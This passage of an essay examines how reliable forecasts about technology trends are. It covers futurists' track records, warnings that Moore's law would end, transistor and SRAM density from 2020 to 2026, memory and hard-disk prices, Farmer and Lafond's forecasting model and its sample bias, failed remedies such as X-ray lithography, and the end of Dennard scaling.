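A fairer method is to choose the forecasters first and look at their results afterwards. The programmer Dan Luu did this with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and every one Luu could score had a poor record. Luu judged 7% of Kurzweil's predictions accurate, 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Luu could check only a few of the designer Buckminster Fuller's predictions, and none had come true. Luu could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or were about dates too far away.

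Many of these forecasts failed because they missed a limit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rise in the United States at about 0.2 years per year. In Luu's view, Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, was remarkably prone to predicting that a trend would continue just as it was about to stop. Someone who generalized from these failures, as others do from failed predictions of a wall, would conclude that predictions of continued growth always fail.

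The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of forecasters. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", or 86% in total. One article that repeats this figure cites a Wikipedia list of his predictions, the same list that Luu scored at 7%.

For contrast, Luu also scored a few people remembered for good forecasts, and warned that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. The engineer Steve Yegge got 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. A perfect record can therefore reflect the choice of questions. In the example of a 60-year trend, someone who predicts every year that it will last another year is right 59 times out of 60, but is wrong when the trend is about to end, which is when the forecast matters most.

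In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's 2002 study started from this list and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications had proved correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the successes in computers and communications to the steady fall in the cost of the underlying technology. These successes belong in the bottom right cell of the table, where people extended a trend and it continued.

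In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared a larger and more varied set of technology forecasts. They found that short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and quantitative methods better than qualitative ones. Forecasters predicted events too early about as often as too late, which counts against the idea that technology forecasters are habitually pessimistic. But both studies dealt mainly with predictions that some technology would arrive. Neither gives a failure rate for predictions that a trend would end, which the argument from failed obituaries depends on.

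### Warnings with a condition attached

Some of the forecasts needed to measure that rate are hard to mark right or wrong. The projections in the World Energy Outlook, for example, are scenarios that describe what would happen if governments kept to certain policies, and governments often change their policies. Similarly, many warnings about chips were that transistors would stop shrinking unless somebody solved a particular problem.

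From the late 1990s, industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan published a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its tables listed what each part of a chip would have to achieve each year for progress to stay on schedule. The engineers who wrote the roadmap coloured an entry white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew of one that could be manufactured. In the editions around 2001, so many entries a few years ahead were red that people in the industry called them the "red brick wall".

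One obstacle was the layer of insulation under a transistor's gate, which for decades was silicon dioxide. As transistors shrank, engineers thinned the layer to keep the gate's control over the channel. By the early 2000s it was about 1.2 nm thick, only a few atoms, and electrons were leaking through it. Thinning it further would have increased the leakage steeply.

Intel kept the layer at about 1.2 nm for another generation. In 2007 it switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which gives the gate the same control through a thicker layer, so fewer electrons leak. In *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, James lists this change, along with stretched silicon and fin transistors, among the innovations that kept Moore's law going after simple shrinking stopped working.

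The red brick wall warning had two parts. The first, that silicon dioxide could not get much thinner, was correct. The second was that the trend would stop if nobody replaced the material. Somebody did replace it, so the continued growth of transistor counts neither confirms nor refutes the second part. It would have been refuted only if chipmakers had stayed on schedule without a replacement. Someone counting obituaries for Moore's law would still mark the whole warning as a false alarm, because the critical years passed and transistor counts kept rising.

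Counting the whole warning as a success would be just as wrong, because almost any prediction is safe if it includes the exception "unless engineers think of something". A fair judge would score the claim about the material and also ask the forecaster for the probability that a replacement would arrive in time. The roadmap gave no such probabilities, so a red entry could mean a 50% chance of failure or a 5% chance.

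The roadmap was also meant to direct research towards the red entries. To the extent that it succeeded, its success helped make the warnings look wrong. Suppose ten walls would each stop a trend unless engineers worked on them early. Someone warns of all ten, and engineers respond and get past nine. The tally is then nine false alarms out of ten. A manager who concluded that warnings can be ignored, and cancelled the research on the next wall, would be relying on a record that only the research had made possible.

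It is hard to say how far this happened with the red brick wall. The warning probably contributed, but laboratories were already looking for replacements for silicon dioxide before 2001, and Intel had strong commercial reasons to find one regardless of the roadmap.

Optimists can fairly reply that a forecast that provokes its own failure has still failed, and one of Aird's readers made a version of this point about Rutherford. Someone who only wants to know whether chips will improve can treat the warning and the response as parts of one process, which in the past usually produced better chips. This supports the causal form of the argument, in which engineers replace each exhausted technique, but not the idea that the warnings were mistaken.

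### Did Moore's law hold from 2020 to 2026?

Even a dated forecast without conditions needs a standard to be scored against. For example, someone might have predicted in 2020 that Moore's law would fail by 2026. If transistor counts double every two years, they should double three times in that period, an eightfold increase.

The Taiwanese company TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, provides two convenient endpoints. Its 5 nm node, N5, entered mass production in 2020. Its 2 nm node, N2, was in volume production by the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*. Apple's A20 Pro, an N2 chip, went on sale in phones on 18 September 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *蘋果A20 Pro首發台積電2奈米 封裝與散熱成關鍵* (2026). Rival 2 nm-class chips from Intel and Samsung were available by July, when TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026) examined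 them.

| Yardstick | Growth, 2020 to 2026 | Doubling every two years would give |
|---|---|---|
| Node name, read as a length (5 nm to 2 nm) | 6.3 times | 8 times |
| Transistors per package (Nvidia, 2020 to 2024) | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| Density of logic circuits | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Density of a typical mix of circuits | about 1.55 times | 8 times |
| Memory (SRAM) per unit of area | just under 1.2 times | 8 times |
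| Memory cells per unit of area, ignoring other circuits | 1.0 times | 8 times |

Late in 2025, Veedrac graded optimistic forecasts of transistor density from 2021. TSMC's 3 nm node had made the densest chips only about 35% denser. This left density below the long-run trend, though not much further below it than at some earlier points just before a new node. Veedrac judged that the evidence fitted both sides of the debate but favoured those who thought Moore's law was in trouble.

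No N2 chips were on sale when Veedrac wrote. TSMC says N2 is 1.15 times as dense as N3E, its revised 3 nm node. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.15 gives about 1.55 for the whole period. This is rough because the 1.35 is for finished chips, while the 1.15 is for a hypothetical chip that is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits. At that rate, density doubles in about nine and a half years.

Logic circuits, which do the calculating, have done a little better. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports data from the chip designer MediaTek in which the area of a logic circuit fell by 40% between N5 and N2. That makes logic 1.7 times as dense, with a doubling time of about eight years. The result also depends on the manufacturer. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* gives estimates of 313 million logic transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N2,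 238 million for Intel's rival node and 231 million for Samsung's.

Processors keep the data they need most often in SRAM, a fast memory that usually takes six transistors to store one bit. TSMC's densest SRAM cell covered 0.027 square micrometres at the 7 nm node and 0.021 at the 5 nm node (N5). It has stayed at that size through N3 and N2, according to 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026). A larger six-transistor cell, which designers use where they need more current, shrank by only 2% between N5 and N2.

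Ahmad and colleagues conclude that "SRAM scaling is dead". Tom's Hardware titled its article about the same node *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, but it used a different measure. It relied mainly on bits per square millimetre of memory, an area that includes the circuits that read and write the cells. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives 38.1 million bits per square millimetre for both TSMC and Intel, with cells of 0.021 square micrometres. Veedrac calls this a gain of just under 20%.

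Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of the area that the cells fill. At N2 it is 0.80, and other circuits take up the remaining fifth. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, did the same calculation for the 7 nm node and got 0.675. The gain came from reducing the space around the cells, much as Moore's colleagues removed wasted space from layouts before 1975, and this source of growth will run out too. If cells of the present size filled the entire area, the density would be 47.6 million bits per square millimetre, just 25% more than today. When grading the 2021 forecasts, Veedrac regretted not having seen how critical the SRAM wall would be.

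**Gate and wire spacing.** Someone who reads Moore's law as a claim about small features would measure pitch, the distance from one gate or wire to the next. The Chip Letter gives a gate pitch of 48 nm for the 5 nm node. Ahmad and colleagues report that TSMC's later 3 nm processes offer a choice of 48 or 54 nm, and that MediaTek chose 54 nm for its fastest processor core because it saved power. Jones noted that TSMC's paper on N2 gave no pitches.

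The successor to the old industry roadmap once forecast that wires would reach a half-pitch of 8 nm in 2028, but it has since moved the date to 2033. It attributes part of the delay to advanced packaging and better circuit design, which have made tighter wiring less urgent.

Density can grow without tighter gate spacing. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* describes how designers build logic from standard cells laid out in rows. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, but its height can be changed separately. One version of the 7 nm node had a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm. Cutting the height to 180 nm would fit a third more cells into the same area at the same gate pitch.

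Chipmakers can save room by moving the power wires to the back of the chip. TSMC does this in its A16 process, which VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) reports is 8% to 10% denser than an improved version of N2. A physicist who predicted in 2020 that pitches would stall was therefore mostly right, but would have been wrong to infer that density would stall too. Veedrac was unsure whether the roadmap was delayed because shrinking had reached a plateau or because engineers had kept finding easier gains elsewhere.

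James thinks the industry is entering an era in which manufacturers add transistors by joining several pieces of silicon in one package and stacking them. Measured by transistors per package, Moore's law still seems to hold. Nvidia's A100 processor of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon. Its Blackwell processor of 2024 had 208 billion on two, which is nearly two doublings in four years.

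About half of that growth came from using twice as much silicon. The comparison also slightly overstates the trend, because Nvidia made the A100 at the 7 nm node when 5 nm was already entering production. But the growth in size continues. Converge Digest reports that TSMC plans packages for 2027 with 9.5 times the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print at once. In 1975, Moore counted larger chips as one of the sources of growth, so it would be odd to exclude them now.

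**Node names.** Logic became 1.7 times as dense between the 5 nm and 2 nm nodes. If those names were lengths, transistors would have become 6.3 times as dense, which is not far below the schedule. The gap will widen again with TSMC's next full node, A14, which TSMC expects to be about 20% denser than N2, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). The 14 stands for 1.4 nm, which would double the density if it were a length. TSMC (2026) puts the logic of a variant called N2U at only 2% to 3% denser than that of its predecessor.

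Companies choose the node names, so a forecast that Moore's law will end at a named node is almost certain to fail. Fortune recalled one forecast that failed in this way, which put the end at 5 nm in 2020. But TSMC's densest memory cell stopped shrinking at 5 nm in 2020, and overall density has since grown at about a fifth of the old pace. The 5 nm forecast is one of the best-known false alarms, yet it was roughly correct by two of the measures in the table.

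The date of scoring can also change the answer. TSMC plans to start producing A14 in 2028 with an SRAM cell smaller than 0.017 square micrometres, which Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* calculates is a reduction of more than 19%, "if achieved". If TSMC succeeds, someone who declared in 2026 that SRAM had stopped shrinking for good would be wrong, but someone who said only that it had slowed sharply would still be right. The cells would be about 1.24 times as dense as eight years earlier, compared with 16 times if density had doubled every two years.

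## Which technologies are counted

So many predictions of the end of Moore's law have failed partly because the trend lasted long enough for them to accumulate. When a trend stops early, people soon stop predicting its end, and few cite it later as a lesson. Survivorship bias can therefore enter through the choice of technology, even when the forecasts are counted fairly. It can also enter through the choice of inventions, because histories of how chipmakers passed each wall mostly cover the remedies that worked.

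### Trends that stopped or slowed

The official air speed record rose steadily for seventy years, from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling roughly every eleven years. An American spy plane, the SR-71 Blackbird, set the 1976 record, and no crewed jet has beaten it since, though some rocket planes launched from bombers had already flown faster. If the doubling had continued, the record would now be more than 80,000 km/h, about twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

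Physical limits would have ended the trend well before that, but a lack of demand ended it sooner. Satellites took over much of the Blackbird's work, and the supersonic airliner Concorde never repaid its development cost. Over the same half-century, deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by more than half, so anyone who measured progress in transport by safety would have seen no wall.

Nuclear power has become more expensive. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares it with solar power, which was about equally new. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use two years later, on a satellite. By 2013 a watt of solar capacity cost about 2,330 times less than in 1956, after inflation, while electricity from American nuclear plants had become two or three times more expensive. For several decades,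 experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

Aircraft and reactors may be poor comparisons for chips. Kurzweil thinks information technology is special, and wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber checked this claim against data in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. They noted that Kurzweil could not have meant it literally, because he had discussed exceptions such as the stall in clock speed. They also noted that he usually relied on price-performance, so they looked at four measures of what a dollar buys.

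Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but growth had slowed for DRAM (a computer's main memory) and SRAM. Hard-disk capacity per dollar had stalled after about thirty years of exponential growth. Muehlhauser and Rieber chose these examples to correct a misunderstanding and left a thorough survey to others, so three slowdowns out of four don't show how often growth slows across information technology.

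Computing has probably held up best since then. When Veedrac graded the 2021 forecasts, the performance of AI processors had grown so fast that the effect of denser transistors was too small to distinguish. Part of that gain came from circuits designed for AI and from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. A "computation" in 2026 is therefore often less work than it was in 2014, which makes the old series hard to extend.

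For about twenty years, chipmakers quadrupled the capacity of DRAM chips every three years. After 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Veedrac's rough estimate in 2025 was one doubling per decade.

Then prices rose, because companies building AI data centres wanted more memory than the factories could make. TechSpot (2026) cites J.P. Morgan's estimate that memory prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024, and the computer scientist Daniel Lemire's finding that the price per unit was back at its 2007 level. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. This implies that the average price was about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as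 consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter.

How much memory prices have risen depends on which prices are used. Stanford's *Memory Prices* uses the cheapest retail listing each month, while TrendForce tracks the contract prices that large buyers pay. By TrendForce's measure, a standard chip of DDR4, an older type of memory, cost $25 in August 2026, 8.6 times its price in June 2016 according to Notebookcheck (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) found that one popular kit of the newer DDR5 memory, which had once sold for $100, cost $599.99 that month.

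A shortage is not a physical limit, and prices may fall when new factories open. But because of the earlier slowdown, better chips would take longer to offset the price rise. When capacity quadrupled every three years, they could offset a fivefold rise in about three and a half years, compared with 23 years at one doubling per decade.

**Hard disks.** Muehlhauser and Rieber blamed the stall in hard disks on floods in Thailand, which destroyed factories in October 2011. Backblaze, a backup company that buys disks in bulk, was paying 4.4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods. Its cost peaked at 6.4 cents and did not return to 4.4 until September 2013.

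The floods can explain those two years but not the next twelve. In November 2025 a 26-terabyte drive sold for $249.99, a record low on Amazon according to Tom's Hardware, and slightly less than one cent per gigabyte. That is 4.6 times as much storage per dollar as Backblaze got before the floods, or one doubling every six and a half years. But by January 2026 hard-disk prices had risen by an average of 46% in about four months. In September 2026 an 8-terabyte drive cost around $400, according to Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026). That is 5 cents per gigabyte, more than Backblaze paid fifteen years earlier, although smaller drives tend to cost more per gigabyte and a dollar bought more in 2011.

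### A test on 53 technologies

These cases show that trends can stop, but they don't show how far to trust a trend that is still going. Farmer and Lafond tried to measure that. They collected cost histories for 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. They then extended each trend from a past date, using only data from the few years before it, and checked what had happened.

Their model treats cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost equals last year's value plus a constant drift plus a random shock:

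y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock n_t has mean zero and standard deviation K, which is larger for more erratic technologies. Equal steps in the logarithm are equal percentage changes in cost, so without the shocks the cost would fall by the same percentage every year, as in Moore's law.

Shocks in this model are permanent. If a factory fire raises a product's cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated any departure from it as temporary, which makes distant forecasts look more reliable than they are.

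To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond averaged the yearly changes over the last m years and continued at that rate from the latest cost. The expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, since a small mistake in the yearly rate adds up over many years. With m = 5, the value mostly used, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for twenty. The typical error at twenty years is therefore about nine times the error at one year.

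Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years. The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because unusually fast years of progress tended to follow one another, as did slow years. They added one parameter for this tendency and chose its value to match the errors, so the agreement in overall size is unsurprising. But that one parameter also fitted the errors well at all twenty horizons, which it could easily have failed to do.

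For forecasts up to eleven years ahead, they found no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had enough data to test this. The technologies' histories include several clear breaks in trend, and the forecast errors include those caused by the breaks. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

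For example, they forecast that the price of solar panels would continue to fall by about 10% a year after 2013, but gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They used the trend as a reasonable default and quantified how badly it could fail, which is more useful than concluding that "the wall will fall" or "the trend must end".

### How the 53 got in

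The result depends on which technologies Farmer and Lafond tested. They report that they chose technologies mainly because data were available, and that most of the data came from a Santa Fe Institute database whose compilers had searched the literature. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied 51 of the same technologies in a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They say that the database comes from published experience curves, which plot cost against cumulative production. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative and that this limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Researchers probably publish such curves more readily when costs have fallen.

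Chemicals and metals also dominate the sample, making up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data stops abruptly because it comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The price of oil roughly quadrupled shortly afterward, and those series miss any effect this had on the cost of making plastics. Long series also produce far more forecasts than short ones. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight makes no qualitative difference.

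After removing near-duplicates, the study had 66 technologies. It then dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over their whole history, a step that matters more than the earlier ones. These included nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, Brazilian ethanol and gas-fired power stations. Some of the 13 had only nine or ten years of data, so they may have been improving even though they failed the test.

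The test uses data that a forecaster partway through one of these histories could not have had. Suppose a product's price falls 10% a year for ten years and then rises at the same rate for ten years. In year ten the downward trend looks strong, but a forecast that it will continue fails completely. Because the average change over the twenty years is close to zero, the test removes the product from the data, along with the failed forecast. A filter that used only the data available at the time of each forecast would have kept both.

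As the main check on their selection, Farmer and Lafond discarded about half of the technologies at random, 10,000 times, and found that the errors still grew in the same way. But every sample came from the 53 technologies that had passed, so the check cannot measure the effect of leaving out the other 13. The study is good evidence of how far costs stray from trend in technologies that kept improving overall. For a technology that has improved until now but may not continue to, the study's error ranges are probably too narrow on the side where costs end up higher than predicted.

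Hard disks, one of the 53 technologies, show how far progress can fall short of a past trend. Their costs fell by about 44% a year in the data. If Backblaze's price in September 2011 had kept falling at that rate, a terabyte would have cost about one cent by November 2025, but the actual price was about $9.60. Farmer and Lafond's full formula gives a shortfall that large a probability of less than 1 in 200. But hard disks appear in this comparison because their price decline slowed. The chance that at least one of 53 technologies would fall that far short is about one in six, so this case alone does not refute the model.

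### Remedies that died

Most walls had several candidate remedies, and a history that lists only copper wiring, hafnium and fin transistors leaves out the losers.

X-ray lithography was one of the most expensive attempts to replace optical lithography. Lithography is the step in which a machine prints the chip's pattern using light, and light has trouble printing details much smaller than its wavelength. In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers thought that optical methods would fail once details shrank to around one micrometre, or half a micrometre at best. X-rays seemed the natural successor because their wavelengths are hundreds of times shorter. IBM invested heavily, and in 1991 it installed a compact particle accelerator to produce X-rays at its plant in East Fishkill, New York.

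Lenses do not focus X-rays well enough to shrink a pattern, so the stencil had to carry details as small as those on the chip itself, on a fragile membrane that let X-rays through. Other engineers meanwhile kept improving ultraviolet lithography, and X-ray lithography never reached mass production. (The most advanced machines today use extreme ultraviolet light, which researchers once called soft X-rays, but they shrink the pattern with mirrors.)

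Bubble memory stored data as tiny magnetised spots that moved through a thin film of garnet. Bell Labs invented it in the late 1960s, and around 1980 several companies were selling it as a sturdy alternative to disks. The prices of disks and ordinary memory chips fell faster, and most manufacturers soon stopped making bubble memory. In 2015 Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, which was meant to fill much the same gap between fast, expensive memory and slow, cheap storage. Micron withdrew in 2021, and Intel began closing the business in 2022.

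In 2021, Veedrac counted on inventions of this kind, arguing that memory had plenty of room to improve and pointing to a surge of new types that keep their data when the power is off. Four years later, Veedrac wrote that there seemed to be little news of any of them. Veedrac admitted overestimating how much it helps to have ten possible solutions to one problem, because novel nanotechnologies succeed so rarely. The original forecast had allowed for this, but not enough. Veedrac now thinks the most boring solution is usually the most likely, which for DRAM means building the cells in layers.

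If each of the eighteen or so new transistors on Mayberry's 2012 list had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If each had a 2% chance, it was 30%. Few people can tell at the laboratory stage whether an idea has a 10% or a 2% chance of working.

The candidates are not really independent, either. Each has to work in factories designed for silicon and compete with silicon on cost. If there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle like these stops them all, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 50%, even with a thousand candidates. Fourteen years after Mayberry's list, the leading processors still use silicon transistors, now with the gate wrapped around the channel.

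### Many routes and technology jumps

These failures did not stop Moore's law. Chipmakers did not need X-ray lithography because ultraviolet lithography kept working. In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen builds a general argument against pessimists on this point: a technology fails only if every way of making it work fails. A critic who finds a fatal flaw in one design has usually shown only that engineers should use another. Critics of the Wright brothers could have been right that no machine would fly like a bird, but propeller planes, jets, rockets and balloons all fly without flapping.

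Branwen explains exponential trends much as Mayberry and Kurzweil do. A trend may be a series of S-curves, in which one technique takes off as the previous one flattens. A forecaster predicting the trend's end would therefore have to show that no alternative will arrive.

That is a strong reply to anyone who counts failed inventions, since every wall could still fall even if 90% of remedies failed. But two of Branwen's main examples, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, are famous because one of their parallel routes worked. Fusion researchers have also pursued several routes in parallel for more than half a century, but have not yet built a commercial power station.

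Branwen accepts that a single obstacle can sometimes stop a technology. A law of physics can rule out every route, and some technologies have one step that is very hard by any method. Aircraft speed suggests a further exception. Engineers had jets, ramjets and rockets, but the speed record still stopped rising in 1976 because too few customers would pay for faster aircraft.

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argued that companies watch for the point where a technology's growth starts to flatten, then jump to a new one that is still on the steep part of its curve. They also argued that exponential growth lasts only if it happens in the chips, in the complete systems built around them and in the number of customers who adopt those systems. They thought this could continue in computing for many more years.

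Denning and Lewis also gave a reason why computing might belong in a different reference class from transport. A chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and shrinking them makes room for more. A car has few identical parts, and nobody knows of a way to make one travel 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol. This difference weakens the comparison with aircraft and nuclear plants, but not with DRAM, which is about as repetitive as a product can be and had a vast market, yet its growth still slowed.

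The best evidence for technology jumping comes from very long records. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied six measures of how well machines store, send and process information in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). Five of the measures go back to the nineteenth century. Over that period, punch cards gave way to tape and disks, and mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes and transistors. All six grew faster than exponentially, so their doubling times shortened.

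But these series contain only record-setters, machines that no earlier one had beaten. Nagy and colleagues had a good reason for this, since tracking the best machine is much easier than tracking all of them when the data are patchy. Because only records count, the series can never go down, and a technology that stalls stops adding points while a more successful one takes over. A dead end appears only if it once held a record. The series can show that there was a way past each earlier wall, but not how close the industry came to having none. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the growth could last, because one of the curves that fitted well would reach infinity at a definite date.

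### Before or after?

Readers can ask whether a trend in an argument like this was chosen before or after the outcome was known. Only the years after the choice test the trend, because the earlier years are probably why it was chosen.

Moore's law does well by this standard. Moore singled out the trend in 1965 from a handful of data points and revised it in 1975. The decades of growth that followed couldn't have influenced his choice, so they are much better evidence than they would be if a historian had found the trend in 2020 by searching for long exponentials. In the earlier example of five walls, this moves the likelihood ratio away from 1 towards 4.6.

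When a trend is named early, its later record can't have been the reason for naming it, but people still choose afterwards which named trends to talk about. Many people in the 1960s projected exponential trends, and hardly anyone remembers the ones that slowed. Kryder's law, for instance, says that the density of data on magnetic disks grows exponentially. It got its name from a magazine article in 2005, and six years later storage per dollar stalled. Like Moore's law, it was named before its later record was known, but far fewer people cite it.

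This comparison includes aircraft speed, nuclear power, DRAM and hard disks because their trends stopped, slowed or reversed. These counterexamples refute the claim that such trends always continue, but they cannot show what share of trends end. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies have the opposite bias, because each was included only if it had improved significantly over its whole history.

The test also works for remedies. Mayberry in 2012 and Veedrac in 2021 listed candidates before anyone knew which would succeed, and the exotic ones on both lists have done badly so far. A list compiled today of the inventions that saved Moore's law would contain only successes. The equivalent test for trends would be to list every technology that people in some past year, say 1975, expected to keep improving exponentially, and record what happened to each, including those since forgotten.

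## The clock-speed limit, which was predicted and arrived

In 2001 Intel expected both transistor counts and clock speeds to keep growing quickly for the rest of the decade. Transistor counts did. Clock speeds had been doubling about every two years, but Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 had a clock only about 60% faster than its fastest of 2004. Engineers had known about the physical cause for thirty years. Some who warned about it also forecast clocks several times faster than any that arrived.

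### Why clocks sped up

A processor's clock is a signal that ticks at a fixed rate, and each tick moves the calculation on by one step. A 1 gigahertz (GHz) clock ticks a billion times a second. A faster clock was the most convenient kind of progress for computer users because it sped up their existing programs without anybody rewriting them.

Pat Gelsinger, who then ran chip architecture at Intel, reported in his 2001 paper *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* that clock speeds had risen fiftyfold in ten years. He attributed a factor of about 13 to manufacturing, since smaller transistors switch faster, and a factor of 4 to design.

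The designers' main method was pipelining, which split each instruction into more and shorter steps, as on an assembly line, so that signals passed through fewer transistors between ticks. The industry's roadmap gave the length of these steps in gate delays, the time one simple circuit takes to switch. Sebastian Nickel quotes the roadmap's figures in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*. A step took 32 delays at the 180 nm node and about 25 at 130 nm. A usable clock pulse lasts at least six to eight delays, so pipelining could shorten the steps only so far, whatever happened to the transistors.

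### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, k. From one node to the next, k is usually about 1.4, which cuts lengths by about 30%.

Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges its gate. The capacitance, C, is the amount of charge the gate holds per volt. It is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulation underneath. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by a factor of k, so C falls by a factor of k. The energy of each switch is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage, so a transistor that switches f times a second uses power in proportion to CV²f. A smaller transistor switches faster, so f can rise by a factor of k.

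Multiplying the three changes gives (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, so the power of each transistor falls by a factor of k². But k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so the power per unit of area stays the same. At each node, chipmakers could have twice as many transistors running 40% faster with no more heat to remove.

The result depends on lowering the voltage. If it stays fixed, the calculation comes out very differently.

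| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage, V | 1/k | 1 |
| Switching rate, f | k | k |
| Power per transistor, CV²f | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² |

With k at 1.4, power per unit of area now doubles at every node, so after four nodes it is sixteen times as high. If designers also hold the clock speed constant, power per unit of area still rises by k, or 40% a node, unless they leave parts of the chip idle or fill more of it with memory, which uses about a tenth as much power as logic.

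Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rule exactly. *Getting Gigascale Chips*, a 2003 ACM Queue article by Intel's Shekhar Borkar, reports that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until transistors reached the 0.7 micrometre generation. By 2003 a Pentium 4, Intel's main desktop processor, ran at 1.4 volts. The voltage had fallen by a factor of 3.6, while the nominal feature size had fallen by a factor of more than 5. Pipelining had also raised clock speeds faster than the rule allows, so processors were getting hotter well before the voltage stopped falling.

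### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor slows down. But below the threshold, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, so some still leaks through when the transistor is off.

In a typical transistor of that period, lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt raised this leakage roughly tenfold, so a cut from 0.7 to 0.4 volts would multiply it by about a thousand. For decades this hardly mattered, because a thousand times a negligible current was still small. By the early 2000s the leakage was no longer small, and each new chip had twice as many transistors to leak. In slides for a talk, *Gigascale Integration*, Borkar (2004) wrote that transistors would no longer be switches "but dimmers".

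How steeply the current falls off depends on the temperature, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier meant to hold them back. Shrinking the transistor doesn't make the drop steeper. Dennard and his colleagues warned of this in 1974, in the same paper that gave the industry its rule. In a passage that Nickel found, they wrote that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired".

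Lowering a chip's voltage reduces switching power but increases leakage, so at some point further cuts are not worthwhile. In a 2003 article, Borkar estimated that this point comes when leakage makes up about half of a chip's total power, and noted that processors were already getting close. Borkar concluded that engineers would have to slow or even stop the fall in voltage.

### One paper, two forecasts

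Borkar's colleague Gelsinger had given the warning in public two years earlier. He assumed that transistor counts and clock speeds would keep doubling every two years, that chips would get slightly larger, and that voltage would fall only a little. Under those assumptions, the power of a leading processor would become "prohibitively large for any practical application". Intel put it at 18 kilowatts by 2008, about as much as six electric kettles. In The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), Gelsinger said that chips on this path would reach the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later. He thought Moore's law itself was safe for ten years.

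*Moore's Law to rule for another decade* reports that Gordon Moore also gave this warning at a conference, saying that leakage was wasting a growing share of chips' power. "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop," he said.

But Gelsinger, who had described the wall, ended his paper by forecasting a clock speed far beyond it. He predicted that the microprocessor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz, have a billion transistors and perform a trillion operations a second.

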